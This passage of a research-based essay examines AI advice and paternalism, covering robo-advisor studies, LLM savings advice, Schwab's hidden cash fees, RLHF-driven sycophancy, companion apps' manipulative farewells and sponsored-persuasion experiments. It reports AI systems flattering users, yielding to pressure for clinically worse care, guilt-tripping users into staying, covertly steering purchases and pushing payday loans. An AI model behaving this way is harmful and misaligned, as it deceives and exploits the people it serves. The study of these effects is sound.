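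| Cash and similar holdings | 19% | 2% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Shares | 56% | 59% |

The average Sharpe ratio rose by 16 percent, mostly because risk fell. Clients also spent about six fewer hours a year on their investments, a saving Rossi and Utkus value at $450. Average fund charges fell from 0.23 to 0.10 percent a year, but Vanguard charged most clients another 0.30 percent for the service. At those rates, someone with $400,000 would pay about $1,600 a year in total, up from $920.

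Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive because investors chose whether to sign up. This self-selection matters less for estimating the immediate change in portfolios than for estimating the long-run benefit. The software made the trades, and few people would have made such large changes on their own in the same month, but some clients might have improved their portfolios eventually.

The service also made people's portfolios more alike. Before joining, the middle 80 percent of clients held between 25 and 100 percent of their portfolios in shares, and afterwards they held between 40 and 85 percent. In the savings model, an adviser who corrected people's errors would narrow the range, but so would one who ignored real differences between them. Someone with a generous pension elsewhere might sensibly hold only shares in this account. Rossi and Utkus got nearly the same results for clients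 who seemed to keep all their financial wealth with Vanguard, but their data did not include earnings, which also affect how much risk a person can reasonably take.

The clients with the most to gain, such as those with high fees and volatile portfolios, were the most likely to sign up and the least likely to leave, which is encouraging for people who want to keep participation voluntary. But these clients were fairly wealthy and already had accounts at Vanguard, with a median portfolio of about $408,000.

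Reher and Sokolinski studied what happened after Wealthfront unexpectedly lowered its minimum deposit from $5,000 to $500 in July 2015. The share of clients from the second and third fifths of the American wealth distribution, who had roughly $1,000 to $42,000 in liquid assets, more than doubled. Before the change, over half of such clients had deposited exactly $5,000, which suggests that the minimum had been an obstacle. The poorest fifth still did not join.

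Because the timing was a surprise, the study gives good evidence that the lower minimum led these people to join. The evidence that they benefited is weaker, because it comes from a model of lifetime saving. In the model, new clients gain an average of 0.8 percent of lifetime consumption, or an extra $400 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Clients over 55 gain 1.7 percent and those under 35 gain 0.6 percent, mainly because many of the younger ones would soon have saved enough to meet the old minimum.

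In the model, the gain would have been 70 percent smaller without the service's better diversification. Tailoring to age and to wealth contributed about equally, so even a little personal information was useful. But a short form can collect someone's age and wealth, and neither is the kind of intimate knowledge Mill thought outsiders lacked.

### What it costs to let people refuse

Sunstein generally wants people to be free to reject a choice engine's recommendation. The French service makes it possible to estimate what savers lose by having that freedom. When a saver's portfolio drifts too far from its target, the software emails the saver a suggested correction, and the saver decides whether to make it.

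In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2024) compared subscribers with "robo-curious" savers, who had started signing up but not finished. This comparison is better than one with the whole workforce, since both groups had shown some interest. It doesn't remove selection bias, because the second group had still decided against the service.

Subscribers' returns rose by about 2.6 percent a year after fees, and roughly half of that came from how they adjusted their portfolios over time. An alert closed about three quarters of the average gap between a subscriber's actual and recommended holdings of shares. People were less likely to follow the recommendations when markets were falling, in late 2018 and early 2020. Even so, if the software had made every correction automatically, subscribers would have earned only about 0.025 percent a year more on average,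 or about €9 on the average plan of €34,811.

In an earlier German study, however, very few households followed unbiased advice, and Rossi and Utkus conclude from this that advice has to be automatic to work. The French savers may have responded better because they had asked for the service. People in the emotional support experiments similarly benefited more from an AI they had chosen.

A welfarist who favours coercion would care more about the people who declined. Of about 190,000 savers who began signing up, fewer than 15,000 subscribed. If the service caused the whole 2.6 percent gain, those who declined gave up about a hundred times as much each year as subscribers lost by keeping control. But Bianchi and Brière attribute the extra returns to greater exposure to standard investment risks. Higher returns in exchange for more risk aren't a clear gain for someone who dislikes risk, so some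 who declined may have chosen well.

Two of these studies have links to the companies involved. Brière works for Amundi, which supplied the French data, and Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020.

### Advice from a language model

A robo-advisor asks every client the same questions, but people who ask ChatGPT about their savings have to decide what to tell it and may leave out something important. Choukhmane and colleagues therefore had about 1,000 American adults write their own prompts, describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest. Only about a third of the descriptions included a dollar amount.

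The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22. For each simulated year, a program took a prompt from someone with a similar age, income and employment status, inserted the simulated person's figures, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Another model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The program drew that year's pay changes, job losses and market returns at random, updated the person's savings, and moved on to the next year with a new prompt. GPT-5.2 had no memory of its earlier advice.

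Most respondents would have moved closer to life cycle theory by following the advice. A third of them held no shares, whereas more than 99 percent of the simulated people came to own some, mostly through diversified funds. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while nearly all the simulated people had a substantial buffer by the age of 30. The model's advice also went beyond respondents' own concerns. Emergency savings or something similar came up in 83 percent of its replies, though only 6 percent of respondents had raised the subject.

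This comparison makes the advice look more effective than it would be in practice, because the simulated people always follow it. They can lose their jobs, but they never face unexpected expenses such as a medical bill or a broken boiler. Choukhmane and colleagues measured the quality of the advice but did not establish whether real people would act on it.

The advice was worse at handling change. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, the model had them cut their spending by about half too, even though many had emergency savings. In the life cycle benchmark, spending hardly fell. The model also had retired people spend too little of their savings, and it let portfolios drift with the market. Ordinary investors correct about half of such drift, according to earlier research that Choukhmane and colleagues cite. A robo-advisor that trades automatically would correct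 most of it.

To find out how much of this was due to the prompts, the researchers wrote a detailed one that gave the person's full finances, set out assumptions about taxes and returns, and told the model to act as a professional adviser. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss and recovered faster, but portfolios drifted as much as before. Missing information therefore probably caused some of the errors, as in Mill's knowledge objection, but the drift persisted even when the model had all the relevant facts.

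### A possible case of AI paternalism

GPT-5.2 recommended so much saving that Choukhmane and colleagues suggest its advice may reflect "a form of paternalism". They asked how patient a person would have to be for the advice to be ideal. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the weight someone gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's, which is normally a little below 1. The discount factor that best fitted the advice was 1.044. Compounded over 40 years, it makes well-being at 65 count more than five times as much as well-being at 25.

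Hardly anyone would choose that weighting. A wish to leave money to their children might have justified it, but almost no respondents mentioned one. In the savings model, a tilt like this belongs in *b* because it pushes nearly everyone in the same direction. A welfarist could defend it as a correction for people who will follow only part of the advice. Someone who ought to save 15 percent but does half of what she is told is better off being told to save 30. But someone who follows the advice exactly would give up a lot in her twenties and thirties to save money she may never spend.

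The model's advice may not have been optimized for anyone's welfare. About 30 percent of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10 percent, which suggests it relied on rules of thumb. With the researchers' own prompt, the implied discount factor fell to 0.99, so the model could give less lopsided advice with enough information and clear instructions. Either way, users who ask how much to save have agreed to receive advice, but not to a standard that puts so much weight on their old age, and the replies don't mention any such standard.

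### Who gets worse advice

Choukhmane and colleagues also reran the simulation using only one group's prompts at a time. The simulated people had the same pay, job losses and market returns in each run, so any differences came from the group's prompts and the model's responses to them.

| Prompts written by | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with low rather than high financial literacy | 4.1% lower | Less in shares |
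| People who hadn't used AI for financial advice, rather than those who had | 5.7% lower | Lower saving |
| Women rather than men | 4.1% lower | Less in shares |

These gaps are small compared with the improvement over what most respondents were doing. They are still awkward for the welfarist, because people who know little about finance are the ones an adviser is supposed to help most. But lower wealth isn't always worse. A cautious woman who asks for safe investments and gets them will probably end up with less money and may be content with that.

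For gender, the researchers could separate the effect of what people wrote from the effect of the gender label. They took the 83 percent of prompts that didn't mention gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. Prompts written by women led to an allocation to shares 0.92 percentage points lower than prompts written by men, regardless of the label. Labelling the writer a woman lowered the allocation by another 0.54 points, whoever wrote the prompt.

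In Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an article from MIT's business school, Choukhmane says some variation of this kind may be reasonable, because men and women differ in life expectancy and in the risks to their income. He would ideally like the model to make such inferences explicit. That would help with the knowledge objection, since an inference from gender is a general presumption in Mill's sense. A woman who has a secure job and is comfortable with risk could correct it, but only if she knew about it.

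OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.2, and they may handle a job loss better. The gaps that come from people's prompts could last longer, unless assistants start asking for missing information. An assistant that already had a user's account balances would depend less on how well she described them.

### How human advisers compare

Without automated advice, many people would take their questions to a human adviser, who can meet them, ask about their lives and notice when they are worried. If this contact led to tailored advice, human advisers should be good at fitting portfolios to their clients.

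*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) found little sign of this in the records of over 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients at four large Canadian financial institutions. Clients' characteristics, including age, income, investment horizon and risk tolerance, explained only 13 percent of the variation in the proportion they held in shares. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 32 percent. Moving a typical client from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th would change the proportion held in shares by 20 percentage points.

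Cautious clients may pick cautious advisers, so the researchers looked at clients who had changed advisers. This let them account for any lasting trait of the client, including traits that weren't in the records. These traits explained 30 percent of the variation, and adding the adviser raised that to 45 percent. Clients' unrecorded traits therefore mattered, but the adviser still made a large difference. The best predictor of a client's portfolio was the adviser's own portfolio.

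This resembles the doctor who values long life above everything and presses the same careful regime on all her patients. The advisers had plenty of information about their clients but seem to have made limited use of it. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016) found that most advisers invested their own money the same way they advised their clients to, trading often, buying expensive funds and chasing past returns, so greed does not fully explain their recommendations. They were sincere but mistaken, as the fallibility objection describes.

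The advice was also expensive. Foerster and colleagues estimate that advisers led clients to hold 30 percentage points more of their portfolios in shares. If shares return 6 percent a year more than safe investments, the extra shares would add about 1.8 percent a year to returns. But clients paid 1.7 percent a year more in fees than they would have for a fund that automatically adjusts its mix of investments as the client ages, so fees took nearly all the gain. Advisers may have helped in other ways, for example with tax or by calming nervous clients.

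A robo-advisor is cheaper and more consistent than these advisers. Two people who give the same answers get the same portfolio, which no longer depends on whether their adviser likes Canadian shares. The software replaces the separate biases of thousands of advisers with whatever bias its designers have built in. Nearly every client gains if that bias is small and is worse off if the company profits from making it larger.

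### The cash in Schwab's portfolios

A case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shows how this can happen. The brokerage Charles Schwab launched a robo-advisor in 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory or hidden fees. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much of their money stayed in cash, although its own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns without lowering their risk.

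Schwab profited from the cash by moving it to an affiliated bank, lending it out, and keeping the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. If a client had $50,000 in the service, a tenth of it in cash, and the bank earned 2 percentage points more than it paid, Schwab would make $100 a year, the same as from a 0.2 percent fee. The actual share in cash ranged from 6 to 29.4 percent, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). In roughly the same years, Vanguard's service reduced its clients' cash to 2 percent.

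Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The case is an example of a bias that better information about clients would not have reduced. The bias would also have been hard for a client to detect, because cautious investors often hold cash for good reasons, and each client's cash share looked like the result of their own answers. The SEC, unlike clients, had the company's internal analyses.

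In July 2023 the SEC proposed a broader rule on conflicts of interest in predictive technologies, including AI. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) explains that the rule was meant to stop brokers and investment advisers from using such technology to steer investors' behaviour in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investor. It would have covered the steering itself as well as misleading statements about it. The SEC withdrew this proposal and 13 others in June 2025. Its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), says that any future action would need a new proposal.

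### Whether a chatbot owes its users loyalty

American investment advisers, including robo-advisors, have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. The SEC brought the Schwab case under the antifraud provisions of the law that imposes this duty, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It is much less clear whether the company behind a general chatbot owes the same duty to users who ask about their pensions.

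The Act covers people who are in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. A chatbot company could argue that its subscribers pay for help with everything from recipes to code. It could also compare itself to a publisher, since the Act exempts newspapers and financial publications of general circulation. In Lowe v. SEC (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exemption to investment newsletters, largely because they gave every reader the same impersonal advice.

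That reasoning would fit a chatbot less well as its advice became more personal. An assistant that recommends a particular mix of funds based on the user's salary, debts and plans for children looks much more like an adviser than a newsletter does. The personal knowledge that strengthens Sunstein's case for choice engines would also strengthen the case for holding their makers to an adviser's duty.

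Such a duty would be most useful against conflicts of interest like Schwab's, or against a chatbot company that favoured its advertisers' funds. It would do less to prevent honest mistakes. The Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves could truthfully have said they were recommending what they thought best. A company could say the same about the advice its model gives, even if the model tells a 25-year-old to save as if only her old age mattered.

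## Evidence on commercial incentives and exploitation

Sunstein warns that choice engines could fail in several ways, including that their designers might exploit biases they could have corrected. Personal data increases this danger because a system that protects people in their weak moments has to predict when those moments will come, and a seller would pay for the same prediction.

### One prediction with two uses

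Tom buys things he doesn't need late at night, usually after a bad day at work. His AI assistant reads his messages, places his orders and tracks when he goes to bed, so it can predict these evenings well. It could hold his orders until morning so that he can change his mind. It could also wait for one of these evenings to suggest that he buy a jacket.

Suppose that over 100 of these evenings Tom places 30 orders if the assistant lets them through immediately, and he is pleased with all of them at the time. If he has to wait until morning, he confirms only 10 of them. A week later he would be glad of those 10 and regret the other 20. The company adds a point for each purchase he is glad of, subtracts one for each he regrets, and earns $4 in commission on each order.

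| What the assistant does | Orders | Score if it asks him at the checkout | Score if it asks him a week later | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places the order at once | 30 | 30 | −10 | $120 |
| Waits until morning | 10 | 10 | 10 | $40 |

A company that wanted only to please Tom would conclude that the delay was a mistake if it asked him at the checkout, but it would keep the delay if it asked him a week later. This small change to the system's objective reverses how the system treats him. If the company also counts its commission, it will keep the delay only as long as it values avoiding one regret at more than $4.

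Tom couldn't easily tell which objective the assistant was following. The company might hold back only the orders that earn it nothing. The assistant would then seem to be stopping him for his own good, and he would need to know which products paid commission to notice the pattern. He probably wouldn't notice a drop in quality either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that instructing chatbots to serve ads in their answers lowered their performance by only about 2 percent on certain benchmarks. In the savings model, the commission raises *b*.

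### Training on users' approval

A company can end up exploiting its users even if it has nothing to sell them. Training an AI system on people's approval, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does, can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how this happens. People who compare two answers somewhat favour the one that agrees with them. A reward model trained on their comparisons learns to score agreement higher, and reinforcement learning then makes the language model more agreeable.

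The last step can turn raters' slight preference for agreeable answers into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a model writes an agreeable answer and a frank one equally often, and raters prefer the agreeable one 55 percent of the time. In the standard mathematical model of this training, the odds of an agreeable answer are multiplied by (55/45)^*s*, where *s* measures how strongly the training favors what raters prefer. If *s* is 10, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives the agreeable answer 88 percent of the time. If *s* is 20, it does so 98 percent of the time. The paper's remedy is to change the training so that the model becomes no more likely to agree than it was before, but otherwise stays as close as possible to the usual result.

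OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases the model's memory of a user made the effects worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory generally does so.

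The GPT‑4o update had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the users' response. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback, the same mistake as asking Tom at the checkout. ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so a wish to sell things can't explain what happened.

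The best-known evidence on flattering personal advice comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first compared the answers of 11 models with those of humans and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

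Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received critical ones.

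Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering version. They rated its replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as objective or honest. The people who most need a second opinion may therefore give their highest ratings to an assistant that flatters them.

These experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. In the live conversations, nobody could check who had been at fault, and an apology isn't always the right outcome. The experiments also recorded people's intentions, not whether they later made up with anyone.

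Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) give a reason to worry less in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 standard economic tasks, such as choosing investments or sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet it drew people away from their leanings, and the choices of people with opposing leanings moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12.

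Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the chatbot's moderating effect to its mentioning things people had overlooked, even when it flatters them. When they made the chatbot much more flattering, the effect shrank, and people's choices ended up about as far apart as without a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 percent had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart. Flattery may do more harm in a quarrel, where people have a stake in being right, than in a decision about how to invest.

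Sycophancy has persisted in newer models. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 on 450 cases about the care of children, older people and animals. A second model played a caregiver who wanted a clinically worse option. In cases where Claude Sonnet 5 had given appropriate advice when asked neutrally, it gave this caregiver inappropriate advice 7 percent of the time in its first reply and 70 percent of the time at some point within five replies. When the caregiver stated no preference, the five-reply figure was 19 percent. In a smaller set of cases about older people, the effect was similar when the patient expressed the preference for the worse option. The conversations were simulated and graded by another model, so they show how easily the models give way but not how often real people press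 them.

### Keeping users from leaving

Companies that earn money from subscriptions, add-ons or advertising usually gain when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how AI companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, hold 200 short conversations with each of six apps, and end each one by saying it was leaving.

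| App | Farewells answered with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or implied that the companion would suffer. Others hinted at something the user would miss, and some described grabbing the user's arm. Flourish, the well-being app that did fairly well in the six-week student trial, was the only one of the six apps that sold no paid extras. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. One app can't show that the business model makes the difference, but it does show that AI companions can avoid such replies.

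The tactics keep people talking, at least for a minute or two. In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, they stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed out of curiosity, but in a second experiment this reply did not increase enjoyment. Among 250 people who kept talking after one of the manipulative replies, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many kept talking out of politeness.

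This tactic requires almost no personal knowledge, and it worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. But "one more thing" would probably be more tempting if the companion could make it about the user's ex-husband. An assistant with months of conversations might therefore be more effective than these scripted messages, though De Freitas and colleagues did not test that.

General assistants can also prolong conversations in less obvious ways. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT steered the conversation in 18 percent of turns and tried but failed to in another 25 percent. People followed its lead more when they saw it as a companion. Newer models more actively suggest what to discuss next. These percentages can't measure exploitation, because a useful offer, such as drafting the email someone has been asking about, may look identical to one made to keep them in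 the app.

### Advertising and commissions

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August and help pay for the free version. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and ads are available in 89 countries.

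The system that selects these ads uses some of the knowledge that a choice engine would need. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model infers what the user wants from several messages, and the system then holds an auction among advertisers. OpenAI says that the ads are labelled, that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that safeguards help keep them out of conversations in which people are emotionally vulnerable (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). To keep ads out of those conversations, the system has to recognise when people are vulnerable, and only the company's policy prevents it from using those moments to sell.

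Other companies have made different choices. Google has shown ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers since May 2025. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep its assistant Claude free of ads. Such policies can change. Some in the industry had called ads in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" before companies began experimenting with them.

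How much advertising matters depends largely on whether it stays out of the answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, participants said which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column gives the average share of their guesses that were right, counting people who noticed no promotion as zero.

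| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

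Placing sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion nearly tripled their share. The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. If OpenAI keeps to its policy, ads in ChatGPT should work more like the neutral list than like the persuading chatbot. Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad talk to an agent sponsored by a business, may be an exception. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of them in September 2026. Users know whose agent they are talking to, but the results for labelled books suggest that knowing this may not help much.

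The readers who were persuaded weren't clearly worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. When offered a dollar in place of their book, people who had used the persuading chatbot were about as likely to keep the book as people in the search group. About 5% changed their minds after learning about the experiment. The harm would be greater if companies paid to promote products that people shouldn't buy.

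Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated experiments by Wu and colleagues on 12 models. In one test, a travel assistant whose instructions mentioned its sponsors could recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at roughly half the price. Ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average, ranging from 17 to 81 percent. In another, a user described money troubles to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. The ten models promoted these loans in 96 percent of trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials.

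The models were following their operator's instructions, so this is evidence of what companies could make an assistant do, but it doesn't establish whether any have done so. Maier and colleagues also found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten models recommended the sponsored flight only 1 percent of the time. This is an easy defence, but the user has to suspect a problem to use it, and comparing prices doesn't protect a person who shouldn't be borrowing at all.

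### Whether the market rewards good advice

Subscriptions remove the conflict of interest that commissions create, since a company paid by its users has no reason to favour advertisers. But subscribers have to renew, so the company still has reason to seek their approval and keep them talking. The GPT-4o update, for example, came before any ads. Among the companion apps, Replika and Character.ai had no ads but used manipulative farewells more often than Chai, which had them. Subscriptions also protect only those who pay, and poorer users are more likely to have the version with ads.

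Concern for reputation seems to restrain companies when the fault is easy to see. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, though the update had done well in the company's own tests. De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of reputation more directly by showing people the different farewells and asking whether they would stop using the app. Needy and coercive messages made people much more inclined to leave and to warn others. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people longest, did neither. A company that wanted to protect its reputation could therefore drop the crude tactics and keep the most effective one. Other faults were also hard to see. Fewer than a quarter of the readers whose chatbot had unlabelled instructions to persuade noticed any steering, and Schwab's clients didn't spot the cost of their cash holdings.

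The evidence on whether competition favours flattering AI is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also compared 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more flattery. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, 55 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

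These results are compatible if people like moderate flattery but dislike too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level users like best. Competition would then keep assistants near that level, which is some protection against another update as flattering as GPT-4o's. It wouldn't lower flattery to the level that is best for users unless they came to prefer less of it.

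Human sellers exploit people too, so a fair comparison has to include them. The Canadian financial advisers led their clients into expensive funds, and a car dealer can recognise a nervous buyer without any data. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the same flattering reply had as much effect whether people thought a human or an AI had written it. Salvi and colleagues compared chatbots with a search engine rather than a human bookseller, so their results don't show that AI persuades better than people.

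AI differs from a human dealer more in reach. A dealer meets a customer for an hour and knows about cars, whereas an assistant may be present every night and know about Tom's bad days at work. But outsiders can test an assistant in ways they can't test a dealer. Maier and colleagues, for example, put the same question to each model a hundred times and counted the answers. If regulators could do this with the instructions and personal data that a real assistant uses, AI advice might become easier to police than human advice.

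A welfarist can still value an assistant that has a conflict of interest. The flattering chatbot in the economic tasks still improved people's accuracy, and many users may be better off with an ad-funded assistant than with none. But the conflict weakens the case for letting an assistant override its user, because Tom can more easily ignore a recommended jacket than find out why the assistant held back one order and not another.

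### Legal limits on manipulation

The European Union has the most specific rule against manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely.

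The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's ability to choose. They also recognise that a system may learn to manipulate through training on human feedback, without anyone intending it. This is relevant to sycophancy, which is also usually unintended.

The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. A jacket that Tom regrets buying, or 80 extra seconds with a companion app, probably wouldn't qualify, though repeated small harms might add up. Promoting payday loans to someone who has just described money troubles comes much closer to qualifying, because it exploits the person's economic situation and could cause serious financial damage.

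American law relies mainly on general consumer protection rules. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, so a company whose chatbot hid its sponsors would risk breaking the law. Labelling them would greatly reduce that risk, although most of the readers who saw labels still chose a sponsored book. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Tom's assistant might not count as unfair, since nobody forced him to buy.

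Banning commissions on anything an assistant recommends would address the cause more directly than labels do. It would not affect flattery, which companies can train into a model without being paid by a seller.

In August 2025, the parents of an American teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and that the company had released it without adequate safeguards. More lawsuits that November alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and delusions. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the teenager's death, and it introduced parental controls in September.

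If such suits succeed, companies will have more reason to measure what happens to people after a conversation ends, but also a new interest in avoiding liability. An assistant's refusal to discuss a medicine may protect the user from a bad decision or the company from a lawsuit, and the user could not tell which from the refusal alone.

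## Conversation records and surveys on whether users endorse being steered

An outsider often can't tell whether an assistant is protecting its user or its maker, so it seems natural to ask the user. Thaler and Sunstein apply a similar test to nudges, which they say should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". This test can be hard to apply because people judge differently at different times, and what they say about AI in surveys doesn't always match how they use it.

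### When the user does the judging

Sunstein sorts nudges into three groups. Some help people reach a goal they already had, such as text reminders for Luke, who forgets his heart medicine. Others help people who admit they have a self-control problem. In the third group, the nudge itself leads people to approve of the result. Mary, for example, likes whichever health plan is her default. Thomas, who is unsure about an operation, is likewise content to have it or refuse it, depending on which possible losses his doctor stresses.

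Sugden replies that Thomas's contentment may not last until the operation. If he reads a medical website that presents the choice the other way, he may wish he had decided differently. His approval just after the consultation therefore partly reflects the doctor's wording. Asking him months later would reduce that problem, but by then he would know how the operation had gone, and if it had gone badly, he might blame the advice even if it was good.

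Asking people beforehand avoids both problems, but they may reject steering that they would later be glad of. Jonathan, another of Sunstein's characters, enjoyed talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off it. He is now glad of the warnings, but he might well have said beforehand that he didn't want them.

Advice that someone has asked for may not be paternalism. Sunstein calls a GPS device paternalistic about means because it is supposed to find the way to the driver's destination better than the driver could. Sugden objects that this would make a car mechanic or a gardener a paternalist too, and the word would lose any useful meaning. Sugden is right if paternalism means acting without regard to consent. But a driver who switches on a GPS consents only to directions. If the GPS inferred that he was trying to drink less and secretly avoided streets with bars, it would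 be paternalistic.

### Anthropic's study of its users' conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly graded each conversation's potential to disempower the user, from none to severe. The potential is mild when a user asks "should I send this now?" but still makes the decision, and severe when a user hands over decisions in many parts of life.

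| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, as when Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments, as when a user relies on Claude to say who is a good person | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions, as when Claude writes every message to a user's partner | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

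The rates are low partly because about 40 percent of the conversations with Claude involved software development, where moderate or severe potential was very rare. It occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

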